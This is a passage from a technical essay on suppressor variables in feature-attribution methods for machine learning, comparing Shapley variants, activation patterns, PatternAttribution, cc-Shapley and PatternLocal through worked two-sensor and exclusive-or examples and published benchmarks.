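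Later definitions of a suppressor differ from Horst's and from each other. In 1974, Conger dropped the requirement of zero correlation with the outcome and defined a suppressor as any variable that increases another variable's predictive value, as measured by that other variable's regression weight. Under another definition, suppression occurs when two predictors together explain more variance than the sum of what each explains alone.

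Friedman and Wall compare such rules by fixing each predictor's correlation with the target and varying the correlation between the predictors. This produces four regions, which *Supsim* (Nazifi and Fadishei, 2022) matches to earlier definitions. If the correlations with the target are 0.5 and 0.3, the regions are as follows.

| Correlation between the predictors | Weight on the weaker predictor | Suppression by Conger's rule? | Suppression by the explained-variance rule? |
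|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Positive | Yes | Yes |
| 0 to 0.6 | Positive | No | No |
| 0.6 to 0.88 | Negative | Yes | No |
| Above 0.88 | Negative | Yes | Yes |

Neither predictor is ever a suppressor in Horst's sense, because both are correlated with the target. In *Suppression situations in multiple linear regression*, Shieh (2006) calls earlier results for two predictors incomplete and oversimplified. The dispute about attributions mostly concerns the strict case, in which the feature is independent of the target. Below, "suppressor" refers to this case unless stated otherwise.

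### The argument against crediting a suppressor

Haufe, Wilming and their co-workers argue that common attribution methods will lead people to believe in relations that don't exist. Their reasons are that these methods highlight suppressors, which are not related to the target, and that people take a highlighted feature to be related to it.

The second premise is true by definition, and the third can be checked with mathematics and simulations. The first is an empirical claim about readers, and it has the weakest support. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) say they believe people typically make this assumption. They cite a paper on LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single input. Its example is a doctor who decides whether to trust a diagnosis of flu after seeing which symptoms LIME highlights.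 The example shows how the developers of one method expected people to read its output, but it isn't a study of actual readers.

The mistake could cause harm in medicine. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in both sexes, but the marker's baseline differs between them. A good model will use the patient's sex to correct the marker. A clinician who sees that sex is "important" may conclude that it affects the risk of disease. One who knows that it doesn't may reject a good model.

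To test the third premise, Wilming and colleagues (2021) reused the 64-channel layout from Haufe and colleagues' earlier simulation as images of 8 by 8 pixels. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images and varied the strength of the signal. They counted a pixel as important if it contained any signal, and measured how often a method scored a randomly chosen important pixel above a randomly chosen unimportant one, where guessing would give 0.5.

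At the highest signal strength, the classifiers and the activation patterns were both almost perfectly accurate. LIME and permutation importance, which measures the loss of accuracy when a feature's values are shuffled, stayed at about 0.6. Permutation importance even assigned more importance to the corner with only distractor than to the corner with only signal.

The ranking of the methods follows partly from this definition of importance. In these data, the pattern estimates the association with the class, and methods score higher on the benchmark when they find that association. A method that correctly reported every weight the model placed on the distractor's corner would score lower as a result. The benchmark results are good evidence that the methods don't locate the signal, but they can't show that the methods describe the model badly.

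### What each method computes for x2

Wilming and colleagues (2023) also derived formulas for the scores that common methods give to the suppressor in their two-feature problem. The following table shows the results of several of these methods on the running example, with Gaussian t and e. Scores that depend on the input are computed for the readings (3, 2).

| Method | What it computes | x1 | x2 |
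|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the output per unit change in the feature | 1 | −1 |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in the mean squared error when the feature's weight is set to zero | 5 | 4 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in the mean squared error when the feature's values are shuffled | 10 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | Contribution to the output along a straight path from (0, 0) | 3 | −2 |
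| Counterfactual | Smallest change to the input that brings the output to zero | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Marginal Shapley value | Average contribution, ignoring correlations between features | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional Shapley value | Average contribution, using correlations between features | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Marginal plot | Expected output given this feature alone | 0.6 | 0 |
| FIRM | Typical variation of that expected output | 0.45 | 0 |
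| Activation pattern | Change in the feature per unit change in the output | 1 | 0 |

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To apply them to a model's prediction, we reveal the input features one at a time, record how much each changes the expected output, and average these changes over all possible orders. The marginal version fills in the unrevealed features without regard to the revealed ones, while the conditional version uses the revealed ones to infer them.

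In the conditional version, the expected output is 0 before we know either reading, 0.6 if we know only that x1 = 3, and 0 if we know only that x2 = 2. With both readings, it is 1. So x2 adds nothing if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, which averages to 0.2. For the readings (−2, −3), where the output is also 1, the same calculation gives 0.3 to x1 and 0.7 to x2, so the sensor that doesn't record the target gets more than twice as much credit as the one that does.

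Wilming and colleagues attribute the success of methods that reject x2 to their use of the training data's correlations. This can't be the whole explanation, because conditional Shapley values use those correlations too and still give x2 a nonzero score. The last three methods in the table also consider each feature on its own. Because the output equals t and x2 is independent of t, these methods must give x2 a score of zero.

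Haufe and colleagues (2024) turn the first premise of the argument into a formal requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature it marks as important is statistically dependent on the target. They argue that methods need it for three common purposes: checking models and data, making scientific discoveries, and finding what to change in the world to get a different result.

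The requirement limits which features a method may mark as important but doesn't require it to mark any, so a method that marked none would pass. Haufe and colleagues therefore call the requirement necessary but not sufficient. They want researchers to find out what users need to know and state it as a formal problem before designing a method. They then want the method tested on data with a known answer.

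They also concede that a developer who wants to prune unused inputs may need a list of every feature the model uses, whatever its relation to the target. Leaving x2 off that list would be an error.

### When the sensor fails

Suppose sensor x2 breaks and reads zero. The output becomes x1 alone, and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 4, four times the error of a model that always outputs zero. An engineer could have predicted this from x2's weight of −1, but not from its pattern entry of 0.

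The size of the loss depends on what happens next.

| Situation | Error without x1 | Error without x2 |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reads zero and the weights stay the same | 5 | 4 |
| The sensor's readings are shuffled and the weights stay the same | 10 | 8 |
| Someone removes the sensor and refits the model | 1 | 0.8 |

On each of these measures, losing x2 is 80% as bad as losing x1. Refitting the model after a sensor fails avoids most of the damage, because the refitted model no longer relies on the subtraction.

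*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) defends both kinds of attribution, each for its own uses. It calls the marginal Shapley value "interventional" and the conditional one "observational". For a linear model, a feature's interventional value is its weight times the difference between its reading and its mean. With readings of (3, 2), x2 contributes −2, so if it fails, the output rises by 2, from 1 to 3.

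Chen and colleagues consider the interventional approach best for most uses of explainable AI, where people want to understand the model itself. They name Janzing, Sundararajan and Najmi, and Datta as earlier supporters. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed an axiom that a feature must get no credit if changing it can never change the output. Conditional Shapley values break this rule. If the model in the running example had the weights (1, 0), x2 would still get a credit of 1 for the readings (3, 2), because it is correlated with x1.

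Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it still got credit under the observational version. They suggest this could help reveal when a model depends on a sensitive attribute indirectly, through correlated features.

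Chen and colleagues mainly tested the interventional version on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their means, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. But this test also favours the interventional version by design. They point out that in a linear model, setting a feature to its mean changes the output (here, the log odds of default) by exactly the feature's interventional Shapley value.

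Haufe and colleagues object that changing a prediction is different from changing what it predicts. Raising x2 by 1 while leaving x1 alone lowers the output by 1, but t stays the same. An applicant might get a loan by changing a suppressor and be no more likely to repay it. The interventional value is useful for getting the loan approved but may be useless for avoiding default.

For the opposite case, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They fitted a model with an L1 penalty, which tends to choose one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit across the group. They call this ranking "true to the data", but it doesn't satisfy the association requirement, as the score of 0.2 for x2 shows. Rejecting suppressors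 therefore differs from both of their positions.

The choice remains unsettled. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls it a source of controversy and compares both versions on census data.

### Two ways of changing x2

Wilming and colleagues (2021) argue that correlated features cannot be manipulated independently. Tests that change one feature at a time therefore produce inputs that don't follow the distribution of the training data and reveal little about how the model behaves in its intended use.

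This objection is weaker when such inputs really occur. If the sensor for x2 breaks and always reads 0, the input is (3, 0) whenever x1 is 3. In normal operation, that input would require t to be three standard deviations from its mean. The model's response to such inputs matters to anyone who maintains the sensors. If x2 is a patient's age, however, the age can't drop to zero while the patient's body stays the same, although someone might enter the wrong age.

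The two sides also mean different things by "changing x2". Haufe and colleagues discuss an example in which x2 is the disturbance that enters x1. If the disturbance in the running example rises by 1, both readings rise by 1 and the output stays the same, which is consistent with the pattern entry of 0. If someone alters only the recorded value of x2, the output changes, and the weight describes this change.

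The difference matters when an auditor checks whether a model treats the sexes differently. Suppose that e is the sex-specific baseline of the blood marker, 2 for one sex and −2 for the other, and that x2 records it. Then x2 encodes sex and has a weight of −1, but the output is independent of sex. If the auditor makes the developer remove x2 and refit the model, the new output is 0.2·x1, which has a correlation of 0.89 with sex, so the removal creates the dependence that the auditor wanted to prevent.

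Haufe and colleagues make the same point about models used in hiring, where a nonzero weight on a protected attribute may mean that the model exploits the attribute or that it removes the attribute's influence from other features. A zero for the attribute in the pattern shows only that the output is uncorrelated with it overall, so an auditor must still check for other kinds of unequal treatment.

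### Exclusive-or

The association requirement has a well-known counterexample. Let x1 and x2 be independent fair coin flips with values 0 and 1, and let the target be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Someone who knows only x1 or only x2 has an even chance of guessing the target, but someone who knows both can determine it.

Neither feature is associated with the target by itself, so a method with the association property cannot mark either as important. But they are the only features, and a model that uses both can predict the target perfectly. Conditional Shapley values divide the credit equally. When the target is 1, knowing both features raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and each feature gets 0.25.

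In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) acknowledge that looking at features one at a time is insufficient. Their example is a target equal to the product of two features with values 0 and 1, but each of these features is associated with the target on its own. The probability that the product is 1 rises from 0 to 0.5 when x1 changes from 0 to 1. Exclusive-or is a better example because neither feature alone is associated with the target when the two are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1.

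Wilming and colleagues (2021) accept that in some image tasks the information may lie entirely in the relations between features, but they regard exact cancellation of associations as rather irrelevant in practice. The counterexample is not a problem for linear models fitted by least squares, because all the weights are zero if no feature covaries with the target. A linear model can learn exclusive-or only if it is given the product of the two features as an extra input. Nonlinear models can learn it without that input, so the requirement is much harder to defend for them.

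Exclusive-or also shows that conditional association can't distinguish the two roles. In both examples, x2 is independent of the target but becomes informative once x1 is known. In the running example, we want to say that x2 removes noise from x1. In exclusive-or, the features have identical roles, so calling one the signal and the other the noise would be arbitrary.

### Suppression as conditioning on a common effect

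Martin and Haufe distinguish such cases by how the data arise. They imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose G depends on the carbohydrates eaten, C, and on whether the patient has diabetes, Y (1 or 0):

G = 85 + 0.4 C + 40 Y + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but both raise glucose. If G is 130 after a breakfast with 30 grams of carbohydrate, the probability of diabetes is about 97%. With the same reading after 100 grams, it is below 0.1%, because the breakfast explains the high glucose. A conventional Shapley analysis therefore attributes a lower risk of diabetes to a large breakfast, which makes no sense as a claim about health.

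Breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, so glucose is a collider, the term for a common effect of two causes. Two independent causes generally become dependent once we know the value of their common effect. The sensor x1 = t + e is likewise a collider of t and e. If we know that x1 is 3, a smaller e means a larger t. Martin and Haufe define suppressors as features connected to the target through paths that contain a collider. Their definition is broader than Horst's because such a feature may also have its own association with the target.

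Their method, cc-Shapley, still averages over the orders in which features become known. It uses the observed value of the feature under study, but treats the other features, which they call its context, as if someone had set them by intervention. If someone fixed the patient's glucose at 130 directly, breakfast would no longer reveal anything about diabetes, so C gets no credit. Knowing C still makes the glucose reading more informative, and G gets the credit for this.

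Suppose that x2 in the running example itself causes the disturbance in x1, as breakfast does for glucose. For the readings (3, 2), cc-Shapley gives x1 a score of 0.8 and x2 a score of 0. Conventional conditional Shapley values give 0.8 and 0.2, which sum to the output of 1. The cc-Shapley scores sum to only 0.8, so they do not account for the whole prediction.

In exclusive-or, both features cause the target, and intervening on one is equivalent to observing it, so each keeps its 0.25. This technically breaks the association requirement, but it seems right. Martin and Haufe guarantee the requirement only when every independence in the data follows from the causal diagram, but in exclusive-or the independence comes from an exact balance.

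Adding causal knowledge doesn't by itself remove a suppressor's credit. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also uses interventions but explains the model's output instead of the target. If two features share a hidden cause, the method's scores equal the marginal ones, so x2 still gets −2. If x2 causes the disturbance in x1, the symmetric version of the method gives −1. Crediting x2 is reasonable in a description of the model, since the recorded value of x2 affects the output.

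Martin and Haufe tested cc-Shapley's causal contexts on 3,000 random linear causal models. When a context feature was mostly a collider, conditioning on it often changed the importance of the feature under study considerably, while intervening on it did not. They also applied the method to protein measurements with a known causal diagram. One protein had a slightly positive relation to the target on its own. Conventional Shapley values showed this relation as mixed or negative, while cc-Shapley values kept it positive.

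The method requires a causal diagram, which researchers seldom have, and it assumes that the diagram omits no hidden causes. Two electrodes that both pick up an unmeasured heartbeat violate this assumption. The number of contexts doubles with each added feature. The method also needs variables with a fixed meaning, so it can't be applied directly to pixels.

### What the results imply about causes

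Weichwald and colleagues give rules for what researchers can infer about causes without a complete causal diagram. The rules combine a feature's relevance for encoding (by itself) with its relevance for decoding (given all the other features). What researchers can conclude also depends on whether the condition is a stimulus, which precedes the brain activity, or a response, which follows it.

| Relevant for encoding? | Relevant for decoding? | If the condition is a randomized stimulus | If the condition is a response |
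|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The feature is an effect of the stimulus | The feature may be a cause, or may only share a cause with the response |
| Yes | No | The feature is an indirect effect | The feature is not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | The feature provides context | The feature provides context |
| No | No | The feature is neither an effect nor context | The feature is neither a cause nor context |

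Encoding results on their own show which features a randomized stimulus affects, and they rule out features that do not cause a response. Decoding results on their own permit neither conclusion.

The sensor x2 belongs in the third row. Other researchers had called such features confounds, but Weichwald and colleagues prefer to say that they provide "brain state context". They think it is useful that decoding models can find these features, and they blame the errors on careless interpretation. A feature in this row must either influence other measured features or share a cause with them, so suppression can reveal something about the brain. In an earlier study, for example, researchers used this reasoning to conclude that gamma oscillations influence the sensorimotor rhythm, on the strong assumption that they had measured all the causally relevant features.

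Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to EEG recordings from 18 people who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. By comparing the two kinds of relevance, they found evidence that the instruction directly affected rhythms over the sensorimotor areas, the visual areas, or both. The instruction seemed to affect other regions, including the anterior cingulate cortex, only through other brain processes.

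Like the guarantee for cc-Shapley, these rules require every independence in the data to follow from the causal diagram. Suppose a person presses a button if and only if exactly one of two brain areas is active, and each area is active half the time, independently of the other. Both areas cause the response, but neither on its own is associated with it, so the rules would wrongly classify both as context.

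### Which question each quantity answers

For the sensor x2, the different quantities are all correct answers, but to different questions.

| Question | Quantity | Answer for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| How does the output change if only this reading changes? | Weight | It falls by 1 for each unit |
| How much error does a failed sensor cause? | Error with the reading at zero | 4 |
| How much accuracy does a refitted model lose without the sensor? | Rise in error after refitting | 0.8 |
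| Does the feature vary with the model's output? | Activation pattern | No |
| Does the feature vary with the target? | Covariance with the target | No |
| Would changing the source of the disturbance change the target? | An experiment or a known causal diagram | No |

Most of the dispute is therefore about what "important" should mean. The rest depends on how people interpret highlighted features, which only studies of readers could settle. If people assume that every highlighted feature is related to the target, even when the method's documentation says otherwise, then Haufe and colleagues are right to worry about methods that highlight x2.

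Wilming and colleagues (2021) suggest combining the two kinds of map by keeping only features that appear in both. This would protect a scientist from false discoveries, but it would also remove x2 from the engineer's list of sensors to maintain. Showing the weights and the pattern side by side preserves more information. Weichwald and colleagues note that if the variables are jointly Gaussian, the conversion by Haufe and colleagues lets researchers apply the rules for both encoding and decoding to a single fitted model. A weight of −1 and a pattern entry of 0 then indicate that the model uses x2 to cancel noise, if there are enough data to tell a small pattern entry from zero.

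## From a linear model to a deep network

An image-recognition network is nonlinear, but its main components are linear models. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and usually passes it through a rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Kindermans and colleagues therefore apply the distinction between signal and distractor to one neuron at a time. The inputs x are the outputs of the previous layer, w is the neuron's weight vector, and y = w·x is its sum before the rectifier. A map for the whole network combines the estimates for all the neurons.

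"Learning how to explain neural networks: PatternNet and PatternAttribution" argues that an explanation method should at least be right for a linear model, since this is the simplest neural network. Failing this test rules a method out, but passing it doesn't show that the method is right for a network with many layers. The paper also gives an intuitive reason to expect distractors inside networks. Each layer makes the network less sensitive to changes that don't matter for the task, and cancelling a distractor has the same effect.

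### What the methods return for two sensors

In the running example, the readings (3, 2) and (−2, −3) both come from t = 1, so the signal is (1, 0) in both. The table below shows what several methods for neural networks return when the network is just the filter (1, −1).

| Method | What it should show | Result for (3, 2) | Result for (−2, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (saliency map) | How the model computes the output | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
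| DeConvNet, Guided BackProp | The signal | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| LRP, basic rule | Contributions to the output | (3, −2) | (−2, 3) |
| LRP, positive contributions only | Contributions to the output | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, nearest reference point | Contributions to the output | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| PatternNet | The signal | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| PatternAttribution | Contributions to the output | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

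The gradient is meant to describe the network's computation, and it does so correctly. To show what in the image caused a neuron's activation, DeConvNet and Guided BackProp carry the activation back to the image through the network's weights. They differ from the gradient only in how they treat rectifiers. A linear model has no rectifiers, so both methods return its weight vector.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the inputs. Its basic rule multiplies each input by its weight, which treats the whole input as signal. For (3, 2), the result is (3, −2), the sum of the signal's contribution (1, 0) and the distractor's contribution (2, −2). The distractor's two parts cancel in the output but remain visible in the map. Kindermans and colleagues use this to explain why LRP images look noisy. A common variant discards the negative contributions and rescales the rest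 to sum to the output. This gives the right result for (3, 2), but for (−2, −3) it attributes the whole output to the sensor that records only the distractor.

Deep Taylor decomposition compares the input with a reference point at which the output is zero. Choosing this point amounts to choosing the distractor, and in this example the output is zero whenever the two readings are equal. The point (0, 0) gives the basic LRP result, the nearest point (2.5, 2.5) gives (0.5, 0.5), and the true distractor (2, 2) gives (1, 0). PatternAttribution learns the reference point from data.

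### The criterion ρ

Since the filter and the output leave the signal undetermined, Kindermans and colleagues need another criterion for ranking signal estimators. They subtract the estimated signal S(x) from the input and check whether the remainder still predicts the output:

ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x)))

The vector v is the weighting of the remainder that best predicts the output, and least-squares regression can find it. If nothing in the remainder varies linearly with the output, ρ is 1.

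In the running example, the correct estimate (t, 0) leaves the remainder (e, e), so ρ is 1. The filter-based estimate (t/2, −t/2) leaves e + t/2 in both sensors, which has a correlation of 0.24 with the output, so ρ is 0.76. The wrong signal direction (0, −1) leaves e + t, giving a ρ of 0.55. The identity estimator counts the whole distractor as signal, but ρ doesn't reflect this error because there is no remainder.

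An estimator scores highest when its remainder has zero covariance with the output. This condition led Kindermans and colleagues to the activation pattern, and they call the estimator that uses this pattern the linear estimator.

The absurd estimator s + m d from Harbecke and colleagues also gets the highest score, because its remainder, (1 − m) d, is still uncorrelated with the output. They therefore propose a new criterion, ρ′, which measures how well the estimated signal predicts the output and subtracts how well the remainder predicts it. They intend the added term to penalize noise in the signal.

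But the absurd estimator still gets the highest score with the new term. Every estimator that meets the condition w·S(x) = y predicts the output perfectly when w is used as the weighting, so the term is always 1 and ρ′ equals ρ. The assumption that the signal has a fixed direction excludes the absurd estimator, but neither criterion tests that assumption.

### Neurons that switch off

A rectifier blocks negative sums, so a neuron's weights need to cancel the distractor only when the sum is positive. The inputs that activate the neuron may have a different signal and distractor from those that don't. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate two patterns, one for each group. For the active group, the pattern is

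a₊ = c / (w·c), with c = E₊[x y] − E₊[x] E[y]

Here E₊ is the average over inputs with a positive sum, and E is the average over all inputs. Dividing by w·c makes w·a₊ = 1. The same formula with averages over the other inputs gives a₋. The second pattern is kept because one could otherwise tell from the remainder whether the neuron was active.

Suppose that t is symmetric around zero and that its sign determines which sensor records it. When t is positive, the readings are x1 = t + e and x2 = e. When t is negative, they are x1 = e and x2 = e − t. The filter (1, −1) returns t in both cases. The linear estimator averages over the two cases and gives the pattern (0.5, −0.5). The neuron is active only when t is positive, and then only x1 records the target. The two-part estimator correctly gives (1, 0) when t is positive and (0, −1) when t is negative. If the signal and distractor directions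 are the same for all inputs, as in the original running example, both estimators give (1, 0).

### Sending patterns back through the layers

A program computes a gradient by working backwards from the output. Each active neuron multiplies the value it receives by its weights and passes the products to its inputs, and each input adds up the products it receives. PatternNet replaces the weights with the entries of a₊, so the result is an estimate of the signal in the image. PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by the corresponding entry of a₊, so the result shows how much each part of that signal contributes to the output. Once the patterns are known, either result takes no longer to compute than a gradient.

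Both methods inherit a weakness of gradients. Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, demonstrate it for PatternAttribution with a small network that receives the two sensor readings. Its output follows t up to 1 and then stays at 1:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 + x2)

For the readings (4, 2), t is 2 and the output is 1. The rectified neuron is off because 1 − 4 + 2 is negative, so it passes nothing back to the inputs. PatternAttribution therefore returns (0, 0), as if neither sensor had contributed to the output.

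Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, here (0, 0), and multiplying the average by the readings. The neuron is on for the first half of the path, which gives (2, −1), but x2 again gets a nonzero score. Schwarzenberg and Castle combine the two methods by computing PatternAttribution's modified gradient at each step of the path. The result is (2, 0), so x2's score is now zero.

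The method sets the contribution of the sensor without signal to zero, but it does not separate the signal from the distractor in x1, because it multiplies by the whole reading. With the plain filter (1, −1) and the readings (3, 2), it returns (3, 0), although the signal contributes only 1. With the readings (−2, −3), it returns (−2, 0), so it assigns a negative contribution to the only sensor that records the target.

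### The VGG-16 tests

In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues tested their estimators on VGG-16, a widely used image classifier at the time. It has 13 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image, followed by three dense layers, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. They fitted the estimators on half of the ImageNet training images and the regressions for ρ on the other half, then reported results for 50,000 other images.

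Random directions removed almost none of the information about the neurons' outputs. The filter-based estimator removed some in the first layer, but in the higher layers it was not much better than random. Both learned estimators did far better throughout. They performed about equally in all but one convolutional layer, and the two-part estimator was best in the dense layers.

This comparison favours the learned estimators, because Kindermans and colleagues derived them by maximizing ρ. Testing on separate images shows that the patterns generalize, but not that they identify the signal. The result also shows that filters and patterns differ strongly inside a real network. This is expected, because a pattern depends on the correlations between neighbouring parts of an image.

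A second test used the maps for the whole network. Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the patches by their total attribution. They then replaced the top 100 patches one after another with each patch's average colour. The faster the network's confidence in its original answer fell, the better they rated the map. From worst to best, the order was:

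1. random patches
2. the linear estimator
3. the filter-based estimator
4. the identity estimator
5. the two-part estimator, by a large margin

The activation pattern is exactly right for a linear model and did well on ρ, but here it did worse than the weights and worse than treating the whole image as signal. Only the two-part version did well on both tests, so the linear theory alone can't explain PatternAttribution's success on this network.

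The degradation test also measures something other than where the signal is. Replacing a patch with its average can change the output even if the patch only helped to cancel noise, just as a sensor failure can, so a correct map of the signal will not necessarily score highest. When Schwarzenberg and Castle repeated the test on VGG-16, their combined method beat nine others, including PatternAttribution and integrated gradients. But PatternAttribution did only about as well as Guided BackProp, which returns the filter for a linear model. Schwarzenberg and Castle acknowledge that researchers dispute the test and consider their ranking definitive only against methods without adjustable settings.

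Harbecke and colleagues tried PatternAttribution on text, using a network that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The method highlighted word pairs with a clear sentiment and mostly ignored uninformative ones. They judged these explanations by eye, as Kindermans and colleagues did when they called their own maps crisp. Such judgements are weak evidence, because a map can look convincing without depending much on what the network has learned.

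### Maps that ignore the later layers

One check for this problem is to replace a network's trained weights with random numbers. This changes the network's decisions drastically, so a map that explains them should change too. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt et al., 2019) examined eight methods that modify the backward pass, including LRP, Guided BackProp and PatternAttribution. All except DeepLIFT produced maps that were independent of the weights in the later layers, where a network mostly distinguishes between classes. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with a reference value.

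The cause is easiest to see in rules that use only nonnegative numbers, such as the LRP variant that discards negative contributions. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and the backward pass multiplies by a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) at each layer. After three layers, starting from one output neuron, (1, 0), gives (14, 13), and starting from the other, (0, 1), gives (13, 14). These maps are almost identical, even if one neuron stands for a cat and the other for a dog. As the number of layers grows, the maps from all starting points approach the same map, up to overall strength.

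Sixt and colleagues prove this convergence for nonnegative rules and observe it, without proof, for PatternAttribution. They also find that PatternNet's patterns drift towards the direction in which a layer's inputs vary most. This may be because the formula for the activation pattern multiplies a weight vector by Σ, which stretches the vector most in that direction. The same stretching can make unrelated maps from two samples agree. One such multiplication makes a pattern easier to interpret as a map of the output, but a long chain of them can remove the differences between outputs.

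Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer another explanation, which covers Guided BackProp, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and RectGrad. A neuron is active when its weight vector points within 90 degrees of the input, so the sum of many active neurons' weight vectors, with negative terms discarded, points roughly towards the input. They prove that for a network with one large hidden layer of random weights, the map is approximately proportional to the input. This explains why an untrained network can produce a recognizable picture of the object.

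It also means that, in such a network, these methods behave like the identity estimator and return the distractor along with the signal. Zheng and colleagues defend the maps as showing the input information that the network uses, rather than a score for each pixel. That defence is weak because an untrained network produces a similar map without having learned anything about the object. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a more recent taxonomy, still lists failing checks of this kind as the typical problem with methods that modify the backward rules.

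### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues avoid the backward pass. Their method, PatternLocal, treats the network as a single function and explains its output for one input, x*, in three steps:

1. Fit a linear model that imitates the network near x*. LIME can do this, as can KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear regression. The fitted model has weights w.
2. Apply these weights to the training inputs, which gives each one a surrogate output ỹ = w·x.
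3. Regress the features of the training inputs on ỹ, giving more weight to inputs near x*.

With a ridge penalty λ and centred data, the resulting pattern is

a = Cov(x, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

The covariance and variance are weighted by a kernel, a function that decreases with distance from x*. The result is the activation pattern for a local model and local data. Gjølbye and colleagues regress on the surrogate output rather than the true label because using the label would explain the task instead of the network. To reduce the number of features, they can first group pixels into patches called superpixels.

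They illustrate the method with a version of exclusive-or that includes a suppressor. Let t1, t2 and e be independent, and let the three sensors record

x1 = t1 + e, x2 = t2 − e, x3 = e

The target is whether t1 and t2 have the same sign. Neither is informative by itself, and x3 contains only the disturbance. A model can recover the target exactly from the sign of

(x1 − x3)(x2 + x3) = t1 t2

The gradient of this product is (t2, t1, t1 − t2), so x3 has a nonzero weight wherever t1 and t2 differ. At every point, the three weights satisfy w1 − w2 + w3 = 0.

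The covariances of x3 with the three sensors are Var(e), −Var(e) and Var(e). The covariance of x3 with the surrogate output is therefore Var(e) times (w1 − w2 + w3), which is zero. If t1 and t2 have variance 1, the full pattern is proportional to (w1, w2, 0). Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that PatternLocal removes the suppressor for any kernel that depends only on distance.

### How a local kernel brings the suppressor back

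The conclusion doesn't follow, because the derivation in the paper's supplement uses the covariances of the whole data set. The method itself uses covariances weighted by the kernel, and these are different. If all three hidden quantities are Gaussian with variance 1 and the kernel is exp(−|x − x*|² / 2h²), where h is its width, the weighted covariance matrix is

(Σ⁻¹ + I/h²)⁻¹

At a point with t1 = 0 and t2 = 1, the weights are (1, 0, −1). With the unweighted matrix Σ, the pattern is (1, 0, 0), which matches the prediction in the supplement. With a kernel of width 1, the pattern is proportional to (5, 1, −2). The entry for the suppressor x3 is two-fifths the size of the entry for x1, and x2 also has a small entry. The following table shows the effect of other widths.

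| Kernel width h | Pattern, scaled so that its first entry is 1 |
|---|---|
| Infinite (all inputs count equally) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0.08, −0.09) |
| 1 | (1, 0.20, −0.40) |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.14, −0.69) |
| Close to zero | (1, 0, −1) |

As the kernel narrows, the pattern approaches the weights it was supposed to correct. A narrow kernel keeps only inputs in a small ball around x*, where the features vary by nearly equal amounts and almost independently. The selected data therefore no longer contain the correlation between x3 and the other sensors that is needed to identify the disturbance.

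In a simulation with 2,500 samples, Gjølbye and colleagues found an average score close to zero for x3. A wide kernel could produce this result because its covariances are close to those of the whole data set. The explanation would then be local only in its weights. A wide kernel works in this example because the disturbance affects the sensors in the same way everywhere. If the effect varied by region, a wide kernel would average over the regions, but a narrow one would leave the suppressor in place.

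In their benchmark tests, they chose the kernel width and the penalty by comparing maps with the correct answers on validation images. This was a fair way to compare methods at their best, although several competing methods had no settings to adjust. Someone with real data has no correct answers and would have to choose the width another way.

### Shapes in noise and artificial lesions

Both benchmarks contain images with a known signal. Clark, Wilming and Haufe designed XAI-TRIS, in which a network must classify noisy images by the T and L shapes in them. In the linear task, each shape has a fixed position and appears in only one class. In the exclusive-or task, both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. In the third task, a T or an L appears at a random position and rotation.

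The noise is either independent in each pixel or smoothed so that neighbouring pixels are correlated. Smoothing turns background pixels into suppressors, because they contain information about the noise covering the shape. The benchmark counts the pixels of the shapes as important, even in the exclusive-or task, where no pixel is associated with the class on its own.

Gjølbye and colleagues mention that PatternNet and PatternAttribution had already shown weaknesses on the nonlinear tasks. They compared PatternLocal with LIME, several gradient methods and two edge detectors, using 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels and networks with at least 90% accuracy. PatternLocal clearly did best on the exclusive-or task and on moving shapes in independent noise. When they gradually replaced independent noise with correlated noise in another exclusive-or test, PatternLocal's performance stayed stable while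 the other methods' declined. This is the best evidence that PatternLocal reduces the effect of suppressors.

For moving shapes in correlated noise, however, the edge detectors did as well as PatternLocal or better. An edge detector doesn't use the network, so it can't explain the network's decisions. It succeeds because the shapes have sharp outlines and the smoothed background doesn't. A high score on this task is therefore poor evidence that a method has explained the network.

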